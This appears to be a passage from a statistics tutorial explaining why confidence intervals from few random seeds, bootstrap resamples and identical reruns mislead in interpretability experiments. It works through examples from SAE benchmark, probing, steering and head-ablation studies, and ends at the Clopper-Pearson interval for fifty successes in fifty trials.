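Armstrong and colleagues had only five model families to resample, and many interpretability papers have only three or five seeds. Even if every run is a true replicate for the researchers' claim, they must estimate both the average result and the variation between runs from the same few numbers. With three runs, their estimate of the variation is very poor.

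### Why 1.96 is too small

Suppose single runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of n runs then lies within 1.96 standard errors of μ in 95% of repeated studies, provided the researcher calculates the standard error from σ. In practice nobody knows σ, so researchers use the standard deviation s of their own runs. The distance from their average to the true mean, counted in these estimated standard errors, is

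t = (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n).

Sometimes the runs happen to agree unusually well. Then s is too small, and t is larger than it would be with the true σ. Large values of t are therefore more common than the normal distribution predicts. With three runs, t stays between −k and k with probability

k/√(k² + 2).

With three runs, the supposed 95% interval x̄ ± 1.96 s/√3 contains the true mean only 81% of the time. Reaching 95% requires a wider range, called a t interval, which is x̄ ± 4.30 s/√3 for three runs and x̄ ± 2.78 s/√5 for five.

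| Runs | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Actual coverage with 1.96 | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% | 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 30 | 2.05 | 94% | 0.80 to 1.3 times |

Suppose three runs of a circuit analysis give recoveries of 84%, 87% and 90%. The standard deviation is 3 points and the standard error is 1.7. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 83.6% to 90.4% if calculated with the normal multiplier of 1.96, but from 79.5% to 94.5% if calculated with the t distribution. Error bars of one standard error on either side of the mean, another common choice, contain the true mean in only 58% of three-run studies, compared with 68% when there are many runs.

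The t interval extends about 2.5 observed standard deviations on either side of the mean with three seeds, and about 1.2 with five. So adding a fourth and fifth seed halves the interval, and halving it again would take about eight more.

### How little three runs reveal about the spread

The last column of the table comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes (n − 1)s²/σ² for normal data. With three runs, the probability that s is less than a fraction f of σ is

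1 − exp(−f²).

A small spread across three seeds is weak evidence that a result is stable, because the observed standard deviation is less than half the true one in 22% of three-run studies and less than a quarter of it in 6%. This uncertainty is why Kirouane and Petrocheilos had such a wide interval for the spread across their three training runs.

The t interval doesn't fully protect against this, because its width is proportional to s. In studies where s happens to be a quarter of σ, the t interval from three runs contains the true mean only 72% of the time. The 95% coverage is an average over narrow intervals that often miss the true mean and wide ones that almost never do. Researchers can't tell from three values alone which kind they have, but they can compare the spread with that of earlier experiments of the same type and be suspicious if it is far smaller.

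All these figures assume a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check that assumption. If one training run in ten collapses, the chance that no run in the sample collapses is 73% with three seeds and 59% with five. Without a collapsed run, the interval describes only what happens when training goes well. Results can also fall into two clusters, as they did across seeds in one experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B, and three runs may all land in the same cluster.

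### The bootstrap with three values

With three runs, bootstrap confidence intervals are even less reliable than intervals that assume a normal distribution. Researchers often use the bootstrap when they distrust that assumption. In the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, the runs are redrawn many times with replacement and each redrawn set is averaged. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages.

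There are 3³ = 27 equally likely ways to resample three results with replacement. One of them picks the lowest result three times, so the lowest result makes up 1/27, or 3.7%, of the averages. A 95% percentile bootstrap interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it starts at the lowest result and, for the same reason, ends at the highest. Running 10,000 resamples doesn't help, because they only repeat the same 27 possibilities.

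An interval from the lowest to the highest of three runs misses the true median if all three fall on the same side of it. This happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the nominal 95% interval covers the median 75% of the time. For normal data, the median equals the mean, so the same coverage applies to the mean. If the distribution is skewed, the interval can cover the mean even less often.

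With five runs, the bootstrap interval no longer reaches the lowest and highest values. Even the full range would cover the median only 94% of the time, and for normal data the bootstrap interval covers it roughly 84% of the time. Coverage is low because there are so few runs, and the problem largely disappears when the bootstrap resamples hundreds of independent prompts.

### Five results with the same sign

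Researchers may also report that the effect had the same sign for every seed. The sign test measures how strong this evidence is. If a method had no effect and each run were equally likely to come out positive or negative, five runs would all have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so this result is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. Three runs with the same sign give a p-value of 0.25. At least six runs are needed for significance, and six with the same sign give a p-value of 0.031.

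Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, report five such runs. Their method builds a steering direction from clusters of activations on harmful prompts, where the usual method takes the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They score a direction by how well it separates the two kinds of prompt in held-out data, measured as the gap between the group averages divided by a standard deviation. The improvement over the usual direction was positive for all five seeds:

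0.0082, 0.0077, 0.0075, 0.0127 and 0.0100.

The mean gain is 0.0092, with a 95% t interval from 0.0065 to 0.0119. The corresponding p-value is about 0.0007, which seems much stronger than the sign test's result. The t interval uses the sizes of the gains as well as their signs, and all five gains are far from zero compared with the differences between them. But it also assumes that gains are roughly normal. Under that assumption, a method with no average effect would almost never produce such numbers. Five good runs are much less reassuring if the method usually helps a little but occasionally does great harm.

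Guérand and Nguyen state that their interval assumes exchangeable runs and roughly symmetric errors. Five values can't really test this. Four of their values lie close together and the fifth is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, although they report that all five are within one standard deviation. A rare harmful outcome seems unlikely for this score, so the t interval is probably the better guide to the sign of the average.

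A more serious problem is that they also used the five runs to select configurations. They tested several promising ones on these seeds and discarded any whose average gain was too small. A configuration could reach the paper only if its runs had gone well, which biases the average upwards, and neither the t interval nor the sign test accounts for this. They could have avoided the bias by running the selected configurations on a new set of seeds.

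The paper's main results also list a "best" gain of 0.0127, which matches the highest of the five seeds and is 38% above their mean. The highest of five normally distributed values averages 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, so another user would usually get a smaller gain than the best seed's.

The interval is narrow partly because the data split stayed the same, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary on new prompts. A narrow interval also doesn't mean the effect is large. In another experiment on the same model, the usual direction had a separation score of 1.97, so a gain of 0.009 is an improvement of about half a percent.

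### Seed noise in a benchmark for sparse autoencoders

Developers of new SAEs compare them on SAEBench, a standard set of quality tests. Some of the tests make random choices, such as which features to examine, so the same SAE can get different scores each time it is tested. Chanin (2026) measured this noise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running the tests on the same Gemma 2 2B SAE five times, each with a different seed.

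Chanin summarises the noise as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the main results it ranged from 0.2% to 23%. The table shows four of the metrics:

- Sae-probes and sparse probing measure how accurately a small classifier can recognise a concept from a few SAE features. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets and sparse probing only five.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when one removes the features most associated with it.
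- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing features damages the classifier for one category without damaging those for others.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
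| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The coefficient of variation can be misleading when scores are close to zero. The last two metrics have almost the same standard deviation, but the coefficient is nearly four times as large for TPP because TPP's mean is so low. The last column is more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether the noise is small compared with the differences between SAEs.

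To get this column, Chanin considers a developer who tests two SAEs once each. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. Since Chanin estimated σ from five runs, the multiplier is 2.78, and the smallest reliable difference is

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93 s.

The threshold would be 2.77 s if σ were known exactly. A gap of 0.005 between two SAEs on sae-probes is below the threshold of 0.008, so it doesn't show that one is better. On TPP with 50 features, the threshold is almost as large as the score itself.

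Averaging several seeds for each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 s for three seeds and 1.5 s for five, if the developer estimates the spread from those runs. The paper prints 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which are too low. Using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier gives the 1.6 s figure.

A threshold for one SAE may not suit another. Chanin repeated the measurement on three more SAEs and noted, for example, that the standard deviation of SCR with ten features was 0.005 for one and 0.009 for another. That difference could be chance, because two standard deviations estimated from five runs each must differ by a factor of at least 3.1 to be significant at the 5% level. With 500 features, however, the standard deviation was 0.060 on an SAE for GPT-2 small and 0.007 on one for Llama 3.1 8B. This is the most extreme of many comparisons, but a factor of more than eight is hard to attribute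 to chance.

These runs repeat only the test. Testing whether a training method is better also requires retraining the SAE, since SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their features. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one SAE design, differing in a single setting, from three seeds each, and scored them on 34 metrics. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed, so a developer who trained only one seed could have picked any of three variants as the best.

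Nine metrics with a different winner for each seed is fewer than chance would produce. If every winner were random, three seeds would have three different winners with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = 37.5%, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin notes that the result could be due to chance and treats it as an illustration. On another nine metrics, the same variant won with all three seeds, which random winners would do on only about two. Some of the metrics probably detect a real difference, but many are closely related, so the 34 metrics are not independent evidence.

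Chanin also divided the variance of each metric among the variants, the training seeds and the checkpoints saved during training. For sparse probing with one feature, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%. The variant's share exceeded 20%, a level that pure noise would reach less than one time in a thousand, on seven of the metrics.

Chanin warns that three seeds are the minimum for this kind of analysis and that the individual shares are imprecise. They are more precise than the interval from 0.52 to 6.3 might suggest, because there are three seeds for each of four variants. If the seed affects all variants about equally, the researcher can average the four variances. The interval for the true standard deviation then runs from 0.68 to 1.9 times the estimate, and the multiplier for an interval around a variant's mean falls from 4.30 to 2.31. This is an easy improvement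 for any paper that tests several conditions with a few seeds each.

### A random control at one seed

Researchers often take more care with their main result than with the control they compare it to. To show that a circuit matters, they may switch off its attention heads and compare the effect with that of switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The seed determines which of the many possible sets of heads the control removes.

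Xu (2026) used this control in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* to study heads that help a model repeat a sequence it has seen before. On 2,000 artificial sequences, Pythia 1B predicted the right token 4.05% of the time. Xu selected heads that attended at least ten times more than expected to the relevant earlier token, and compared them with the same number of random heads in the same layers. With the original seed, removing the random heads raised the accuracy to 36.05%.

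A control appeared to improve the model ninefold. Xu then repeated the control with eight more seeds on the same model and on two others.

| Model | Accuracy with no heads removed | Original seed | Mean of eight more seeds | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65 to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75 to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85 to 15.60% |

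For Pythia 1B, the original seed had the highest result of all nine. The eight new results have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so a t interval for their mean runs from about 1% to 15%. This interval includes 4.05%, the value before removal, so the data are compatible with random removal having no effect on average. The interval is rough because the distribution is clearly skewed. The highest of the eight raises their mean considerably, and the mean of the other seven is only 5.1%.

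Xu tried to find out why the original set of heads had such a large effect, for example by removing some of them separately, but could not identify a consistent mechanism. The effect of that set may well be real, but treating it as typical of random heads would be a mistake.

For OLMo 1B, the original seed was close to the average, so one seed would have been enough, but Xu could only know this after running the others. Xu recommends at least five seeds when the effect of a control is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one adequate when the effect is small and in the expected direction. This saves computation, but researchers then check surprising results more carefully than convenient ones. With another first seed, the control for Pythia 1B could have landed near 4%, and there would have been no apparent reason to run more seeds.

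Using the control as a significance test also requires more seeds. Removing the selected heads from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy to zero, lower than with any of the nine random sets. The formula that Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues used for random networks gives a p-value of (1 + 0)/(9 + 1) = 0.10. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 random sets. Each set needs only another pass over the test sequences and no training, so running 19 or even 100 would be practical for a model of this size.

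### How many seeds are enough

The number of seeds needed depends mainly on how large the effect is compared with how much it varies between seeds. Suppose a researcher measures a normally distributed effect once per seed and wants an 80% chance that the 95% t interval excludes zero.

| True effect, in standard deviations between seeds | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
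| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |

Three seeds are enough only if the effect is at least about 3.3 standard deviations. Many interpretability results are this large. Xu trained a small model from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and identified a different set of heads responsible for the recall in each model. In one model, removing those heads reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing random heads from the same layer left it at 85%. In another, removing the identified heads reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%, while removing random ones left it at 52%. According to Xu, removing random heads had almost no effect in any of the six models. A seventh seed would add little evidence that the identified heads matter in this kind of model.

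This is compatible with Xu's advice to run more seeds when an effect is large, because "large" has to mean large compared with the spread between seeds, and one seed gives no information about that spread. An accuracy of 36% is far above a baseline of 4%, but other random sets in the same model reached up to 28%.

When researchers compare two methods, they can often reduce the spread by pairing. They use the same seeds for both methods and analyse the differences within each pair. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and their results have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is

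2σ²(1 − r).

Pairing runs by seed helps only if seeds that give one method a high score tend to do the same for the other. With a correlation of r = 0.9, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what it would be without pairing, so five pairs give about as small a standard error as 50 separate runs of each method. With r = 0, pairing doesn't reduce the variance, and it makes the confidence interval a little wider because the t multiplier is larger.

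Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, tested whether language models improve when some layers have wider feed-forward blocks than others. They chose the widths by measuring how strongly each layer of an existing model changes its token representations. For each seed, all the models they compared used the same initialisation and training data order.

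One study first compared 11 ways of setting the widths in models with about 128 and 256 million parameters, using three paired seeds and intervals of ±1.96 standard errors. It labels these intervals exploratory and does not use them for formal tests or to choose a definitive winner. That caution is justified because, with three pairs of seeds and normal data, these nominal 95% intervals cover the true difference only 81% of the time. The corresponding t intervals would be 2.2 times as wide, and even the narrower intervals in the study included zero.

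Mudarisov and colleagues then tested five of the designs at 440 million parameters with five paired seeds. Uniform widths gave an average loss of 3.449, with a standard deviation of 0.022 across seeds. The best alternative gave 3.430, with a standard deviation of 0.023. If the runs were unpaired, the difference of −0.019 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.033, so the improvement would not be clear. If the paired runs had a correlation of 0.9, the interval would be only ±0.013 and would exclude zero. The paired interval excludes zero only when the correlation is above about 0.77.

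The paper does not report the five paired differences or their spread, so readers cannot calculate the correlation. It is also hard to guess, because models with different layer widths can't share all their initial weights. Mudarisov and colleagues acknowledge the omission and claim only a lower average loss, not a statistically clear improvement.

A pilot with three seeds is more likely to underestimate the standard deviation than to overestimate it, so researchers who use one to choose the number of seeds for an experiment may run too few. To have an 80% chance of planning with a large enough value, they would need to multiply the observed standard deviation by about 2.1, which roughly quadruples the number of seeds when the effect is small. An estimate from earlier experiments of the same type, or one averaged over several conditions, is usually better.

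Researchers should also choose the number of seeds before looking at the results. Someone who runs three seeds, checks whether the interval excludes zero, and adds two more only if it doesn't has two chances of getting a false positive. Adding seeds to a pilot is harmless if the decision to add them doesn't depend on the result, for instance if the plan was always to run five.

Extra seeds take much more compute in some experiments than in others. The SAEs in Chanin's four-variant comparison took about three hours each to train on one H100 data-centre GPU, so two more seeds for every variant would take about 24 GPU-hours and roughly halve the t interval for a single variant. Chanin trained another set of SAEs on five times as much text, at about 12 hours each, and used only one seed because repeating them would have taken too much compute. Those SAEs differed from each other much more than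 the four variants did, so using one seed was less risky.

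## When repeated runs return the same number

The width of a t interval depends on the spread between runs, so the interval has zero width if every run returns the same number. With a standard deviation of zero, x̄ ± t × 0/√n equals x̄ for any number of runs n. A bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every resample of identical values has the same mean. A paper can then report "87%, 95% CI [87%, 87%], 3 seeds" with no arithmetic error.

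Exact agreement would be surprising if each run used new prompts. Suppose an intervention works on 87% of all prompts, and three researchers each test it on 200 fresh ones. All three would get the same number of successes only about one time in 250. Identical results therefore usually mean that the seed changed nothing relevant, or that the metric has reached the limit of its scale or number format.

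### Why a new seed can change nothing

A seed can affect a result only if the program draws random numbers and the result depends on them. Many interpretability experiments draw no random numbers, or draw some whose effect disappears before the final result.

Greedy decoding and activation patching on fixed prompts are the simplest cases, since neither uses random numbers. Mean ablation also uses an average over a reference set of prompts, but that average is fixed once the set is chosen. In a patching experiment, the seed matters only if it determines the prompts, the reference set or the random heads used as a control.

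Training a linear probe does use random numbers, usually for the starting weights and the order of the examples. But a common type of probe, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, minimises

L(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖²,

where w is the probe's weights, xᵢ is an activation vector, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This function is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, and an optimiser that runs for long enough gets there from any starting weights. If the optimiser stops a little early, small differences between seeds remain. The spread between probe seeds is then mostly a measure of how close the training came to finishing.

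Saved activations can make a seed ineffective in any of these experiments. Researchers often store a model's activations on disk and train many probes on the stored copy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for probes that read a single layer, because it makes trying out new designs much faster. However, changing the seed after the activations are saved cannot affect any earlier step. If an earlier script picked the prompts at random or sampled the model's answers, every later run reuses the same draw, and a paper may report 20 seeds when its data come from only one.

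### 174 successes on 200 prompts

Suppose a researcher patches one attention head on 200 prompts and counts how often this changes the model's answer to the intended one. It works on 174 prompts, or 87%. The prompts are fixed and the decoding is greedy, so two more seeds also give 174. The researcher could now calculate a 95% interval in three ways:

| What the researcher counts as the sample | 95% interval |
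|---|---|
| 3 runs | [0.87, 0.87] |
| 200 prompts | [0.82, 0.91] |
| 600 prompt-and-seed combinations | [0.84, 0.89] |

The last two rows use the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. It contains every true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For example, if the true rate were 0.80, the standard error for 200 prompts would be 0.028. The observed 0.87 would then be 2.5 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 0.80. (The simpler formula p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives almost the same answer here, with [0.84, 0.90] for 600 combinations, but it fails when every prompt succeeds or every prompt fails.)

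For a claim about other prompts of the same kind, the correct interval is [0.82, 0.91]. The interval based on 600 combinations is an example of pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of the same unit as new units. The second and third runs repeat the answers of the first, so they add no information about other prompts, but counting them narrows the interval by a factor of √3. The narrower interval contains the true rate in only about 74% of studies instead of 95%. Rerunning the script more times would narrow the interval without limit, and with ten seeds (2,000 combinations) the coverage would be about 46%.

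Pseudoreplication is harder to notice than a zero-width interval, because [0.84, 0.89] looks reasonable. It can easily happen by accident, for example when a script saves one row for each prompt and seed and a statistics function takes the number of rows as n. To avoid this, the researcher can average over the seeds for each prompt, then calculate the interval from the 200 prompt averages. This also works when the runs differ, for instance because the model samples its answers.

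Even the interval from 200 prompts is probably too narrow if they share a few templates.

### When zero width is correct

A zero-width interval is correct if the claim covers only the model, prompts and setup that were tested. For example, it is correct for a model's score on a fixed benchmark if the only question is how the model did on those test items.

In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to click on the right element in a screenshot. They evaluated one version of it three times with greedy decoding, on different H100 GPUs. Each time, it clicked correctly on 278 of 510 screenshots in one benchmark and 852 of 1,530 in another. They concluded that training is the only source of variance in their numbers.

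This is true of the score on these screenshots, but Li Chen and colleagues also present the results as evidence that the model can handle real screenshots it was not trained on. That claim also depends on the choice of screenshots. The Wilson interval runs from 50.2% to 58.8% for the first benchmark and from 53.2% to 58.2% for the second. When they repeated the final stage of training with three seeds, the scores differed by at most 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points, which would give t intervals of less than a point either side of the mean. The variation from the choice of screenshots, which they left out, is several times larger than the variation they measured between seeds.

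The choice of screenshots matters more when the difference between models is small. On the first benchmark, the trained model beat the original by 7.0 points, which is probably too much to be explained by the choice of screenshots. On the second, the final stage of training added only 1.0 point, or about 15 screenshots. If exactly one of the two versions was right on 10% of the screenshots, the gain would be 1.0 ± 1.6 points. Neither the identical reruns nor the small spread between training seeds would narrow that interval.

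Kramár and colleagues dealt with the same situation differently. They tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, using a single run with greedy decoding. Since this left no variation between seeds to measure, they based the interval on the number of test prompts. Their overall error rate is a weighted average over several groups of prompts, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. If group g has weight w_g, error rate p_g and n_g prompts, the variance of the overall error is

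Σ (w_g/Σw)² · p_g(1 − p_g)/n_g.

A heavily weighted group can therefore dominate the uncertainty, even if its error rate is low.

### Twenty seeds and an interval 0.001 wide

More often, the seed changes only a minor step. The interval is then very narrow but not zero-width, so readers have less reason to be suspicious.

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) studied whether a model's activations can reveal a bad prediction even when the model's output looks confident. Carmichael trained a linear probe on one layer's activations to recognise tokens that the model predicted worse than its confidence would suggest. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and the model's per-token loss, after controlling for the model's confidence and the size of the activation vector, so a score of zero means that the probe adds nothing to those two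 measures.

For one layer of GPT-2 small, 20 probes trained from different seeds scored between 0.279 and 0.284, with a 95% confidence interval of [0.2817, 0.2827] for the mean. Carmichael states that this interval covers only variation from the probe's initialisation, with the activations and the dataset held fixed. It doesn't cover variation across other text, training checkpoints or kinds of model.

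Other choices changed the score much more. In a related test on GPT-2 small, adding one more measure of the model's confidence to the controls lowered the score from 0.289 to 0.211, a drop nearly 80 times the width of the interval.

The choice of documents can also affect the result. Carmichael resampled the documents 30 times for a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and got an interval of [0.215, 0.270]. Changing the probe seed in the same model gave a standard deviation of 0.019 over seven seeds and a t interval of about ±0.018, so the document interval was only about 1.6 times as wide. It was 55 times as wide as the interval for GPT-2 small, but that comparison is unfair because results also varied far more across probe seeds in Qwen. Thirty resamples are also too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval accurately.

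A narrow interval can also surround a value that is too low. When Carmichael trained probes for Qwen 2.5 0.5B on between 134,000 and 403,000 tokens, the average score stayed between 0.145 and 0.153. With 134,000 tokens, the standard deviation across seven seeds was 0.005. The score rose to 0.215 with about 538,000 tokens and to 0.248 with 896,000. The runs with different seeds all used the same limited data, so they had roughly the same error.

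The spread between seeds was larger for the better estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.020 at 538,000 tokens. Someone choosing the amount of data by how well the seeds agreed would have picked the wrong setting. That mistake could also have affected the conclusion, because Carmichael treats scores of 0.15 or less as too low to count as a detectable signal, and an early measurement on about 170,000 tokens gave 0.134. The score was still rising at 896,000 tokens, so its final value isn't known.

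However, probe seeds don't always agree. For Qwen 2.5 14B, four of seven seeds scored around 0.185 and the other three around 0.251. The reported mean of 0.214 falls between the two clusters, so it doesn't describe a typical probe. If seeds generally split in about these proportions, three seeds would all land in the same cluster 27% of the time.

These clusters are odd because the probe's loss is convex, so fully trained probes should all reach the same solution. Training may have stopped short of the optimum for some or all of the seeds. The probes' directions would have shown how the two clusters are related, but Carmichael did not collect them.

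### Picking the best of 100 seeds

An interval can also collapse when the seed does affect the result. Kramár and colleagues ran into this with probes they trained to detect cyberattack requests. Most of these probes contain a small neural network, so their loss is not convex and different starting weights lead to different probes. For each design, they trained 100 seeds, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and reported its loss on separate test data. Selecting the seed this way lowered test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed.

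The error bar should show how much the reported loss would change if the researchers trained another 100 seeds. The obvious method, resampling the existing seeds, can make it too narrow because nearly all the selections come from a few seeds. Each of thousands of resamples draws 100 seeds with replacement and records the test loss of the one with the lowest validation loss. Any given seed is missing from a resample with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the best seed is present in the other 63% and is selected in all of them. The second-best is selected in 23%, the third in 9% and the fourth in 3%. These four seeds supply 98% of the recorded values, however many resamples the researchers draw. If their test losses are similar, the interval's width will be close to zero.

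Their solution was to smooth the data before resampling:

1. They convert each test loss t to log(t/(1 − t)), so that the smoothing can't produce a loss below 0 or above 1.
2. They drop failed training runs and fit a smooth density to the remaining pairs of validation and test losses. In effect, this replaces each pair with a small cloud of possible pairs around it.
3. They draw as many new pairs from this density as there were seeds, select the one with the lowest validation loss, and record its test loss.
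4. They repeat the draw 20,000 times and report the middle 95% of the recorded losses.

The winner can now be a pair that never occurred in the original data, so the results no longer pile up on a few values. But the width of the interval depends on the size of the clouds, which the researchers set with Scott's rule, a standard formula. For 100 points in two dimensions, the usual version of this rule adds noise with a standard deviation of 100^(−1/6), or 46%, of the spread in the data, which is a lot of artificial variation. The effect of this noise is hard to judge because the lowest validation losses lie at the edge of the data, where few real points guide the fit. The smoothed interval is still better than one based on four seeds, but trying two or three cloud sizes would show how much to trust it.

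The paper seems to use the ordinary bootstrap to compare designs. The best designs beat the simplest linear probe in every resample, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a few seeds on each side largely determine the result. The conclusion is probably still right, because the difference is large. The median seed had a test loss of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the simplest linear probe.

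The error bars in the paper's main figure measure different kinds of variation. The bars for the probes show how much the results might vary with another 100 seeds, while the bars for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how much they might vary with other test prompts. Kramár and colleagues explain this difference, but other test prompts would change the probes' results too, and the probes' bars don't include that variation. A fair comparison would need to account for the choice of prompts on both sides.

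### Results that repeat only on one setup

Even if three runs on one computer agree exactly, a fourth run on another computer may differ, because rounding depends on the order of additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 after each addition, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores finish is usually not why model outputs vary, although many people assumed it was. A language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose order of addition depends on which core finishes first. In one test, the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

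The order of additions depends on the batch size. When a batch has many prompts, each core can compute complete sums. When it has only a few, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a single sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end, which changes the rounding. A prompt can therefore get slightly different logits by itself than in a batch of 64, even though both results repeat exactly. A different type of processor or a new software version can have the same effect.

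A script that processes the same prompts in the same batches on the same machine will therefore usually produce identical results each time, unlike a query to a company's server, where other users affect the batch size. In 2024, before this explanation was widely known, Atil and colleagues ran five language models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output deterministic, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

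How much scores vary depends on the task and the hardware. Li Chen and colleagues got identical scores on three H100s, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that a reasoning model's accuracy varied widely between setups. Li Chen's team used only one type of processor, and a click needs only a short answer, so a small rounding difference has less chance to grow than in a long chain of reasoning.

Outputs for identical prompts can also vary within a run that repeats exactly. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested compressed language models on tasks in Polish that require tools such as a weather lookup. Some tasks came in pairs with the same prompt, tools and step limit, and differed only in how the program graded the answer. With greedy decoding, both tasks in a pair should have produced the same text, but only 100 of 180 pairs did. Yet when Prejzner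 reran one set of tasks with a different graphics driver and software version, all 80 outputs matched the originals exactly.

So the output depended on something other than the prompt, but in the same way each time. Prejzner suggests that a prompt's position in the run may matter, though the study does not establish the cause. Rerunning the script with the prompts in the same order would never reveal this variation. An easy way to catch it is to include a few prompts twice, as happened in Prejzner's pairs.

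The effect would probably be small in the patching example. If success means one logit is higher than another, rounding can change the outcome only on prompts where the two are nearly equal. Another machine might give 173 or 175 successes instead of 174, a difference of half a percentage point. The uncertainty from the choice of prompts is about ten times as large.

### Checking what the seed changed

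Reproducibility and precision are separate properties. A deterministic analysis that succeeds on 8 of 10 prompts will return 80% every time it is run on those prompts, but the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on other prompts runs from 49% to 94%. A study that samples 100,000 new prompts for each run will hardly ever get the same number twice, but with a success rate of 87%, each result would be accurate to about ±0.2 points.

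To find out what runs with identical scores can show, a researcher can change the seed and check whether an intermediate quantity changes, such as the selected prompts, the probe's starting weights or the generated tokens. Which quantity matters depends on the claim. For a claim about new prompts, the selected prompts must change, not just the starting weights.

| What changes with a new seed | Final score | Likely explanation |
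|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Identical | The seed has no effect, so all the runs together count as one |
| Only the probe's starting weights | Identical or nearly so | The probe training has converged |
| The prompts | Identical | The result is stable, the metric is at its limit, or the match is a coincidence |
| Nothing that the researcher checked | Different | Something else varies, such as rounding or the batch size |

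If repeated runs return the same number when they should differ, there may be a bug. For example, the program may set the seed after choosing the prompts, or a function may contain its own fixed seed. An unchanging score can easily hide such a mistake, so it's worth checking for one even when the result looks good.

The second step is to keep the seed fixed and change the setup. The researcher can vary the batch size, shuffle the prompts and, if possible, use another type of GPU. For a patching experiment, each of these checks needs only one more pass over the prompts. If the score changes, the result is deterministic only within one setup, and the size of the change shows whether this matters for the claim. Computing in FP32 often makes the change much smaller.

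Repeated runs that agree in one configuration may not agree in another. In *Mind the Band*, Jin, Kim and Ye (2026) trained vision models to draw a scene from a new viewpoint and measured the image quality in decibels. In most configurations, repeated training runs differed by at most 0.12 decibels. In one unstable configuration, they differed by up to 1.85 decibels, more than most of the differences the paper reports between methods. Researchers who compare several configurations should therefore repeat runs in at least the ones they expect to be least stable.

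Sampling the model's answers at random can widen a zero-width interval, but the USteer experiments showed that an interval over sampling seeds can still be far too narrow for a claim about new prompts.

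## When a metric reaches the limit of its scale or number format

Runs with new prompts or new training seeds can also return identical scores because the metric is saturated, meaning that its scale, a clipping rule or the rounding of its number format prevents it from changing further. The runs can still differ in ways that matter.

### Fifty successes in fifty trials

Suppose a researcher patches an attention head on 50 independent prompts, and the model's answer changes as intended on all 50. The textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives the interval [1, 1], because 1 − p̂ is zero. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample contains only successes.

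Fifty successes in a row don't rule out an occasional failure. If the true success rate is 98%, about 36% of 50-trial studies (0.98⁵⁰) will have no failures. In those studies the formula gives the interval [1, 1], which misses the true rate, so its coverage at that success rate can't be higher than 64%.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every success rate that would produce a result at least this extreme with a probability of 2.5% or more. For 50 successes in 50 trials, the condition is

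p⁵⁰ ≥ 0.025, so p ≥ 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929.

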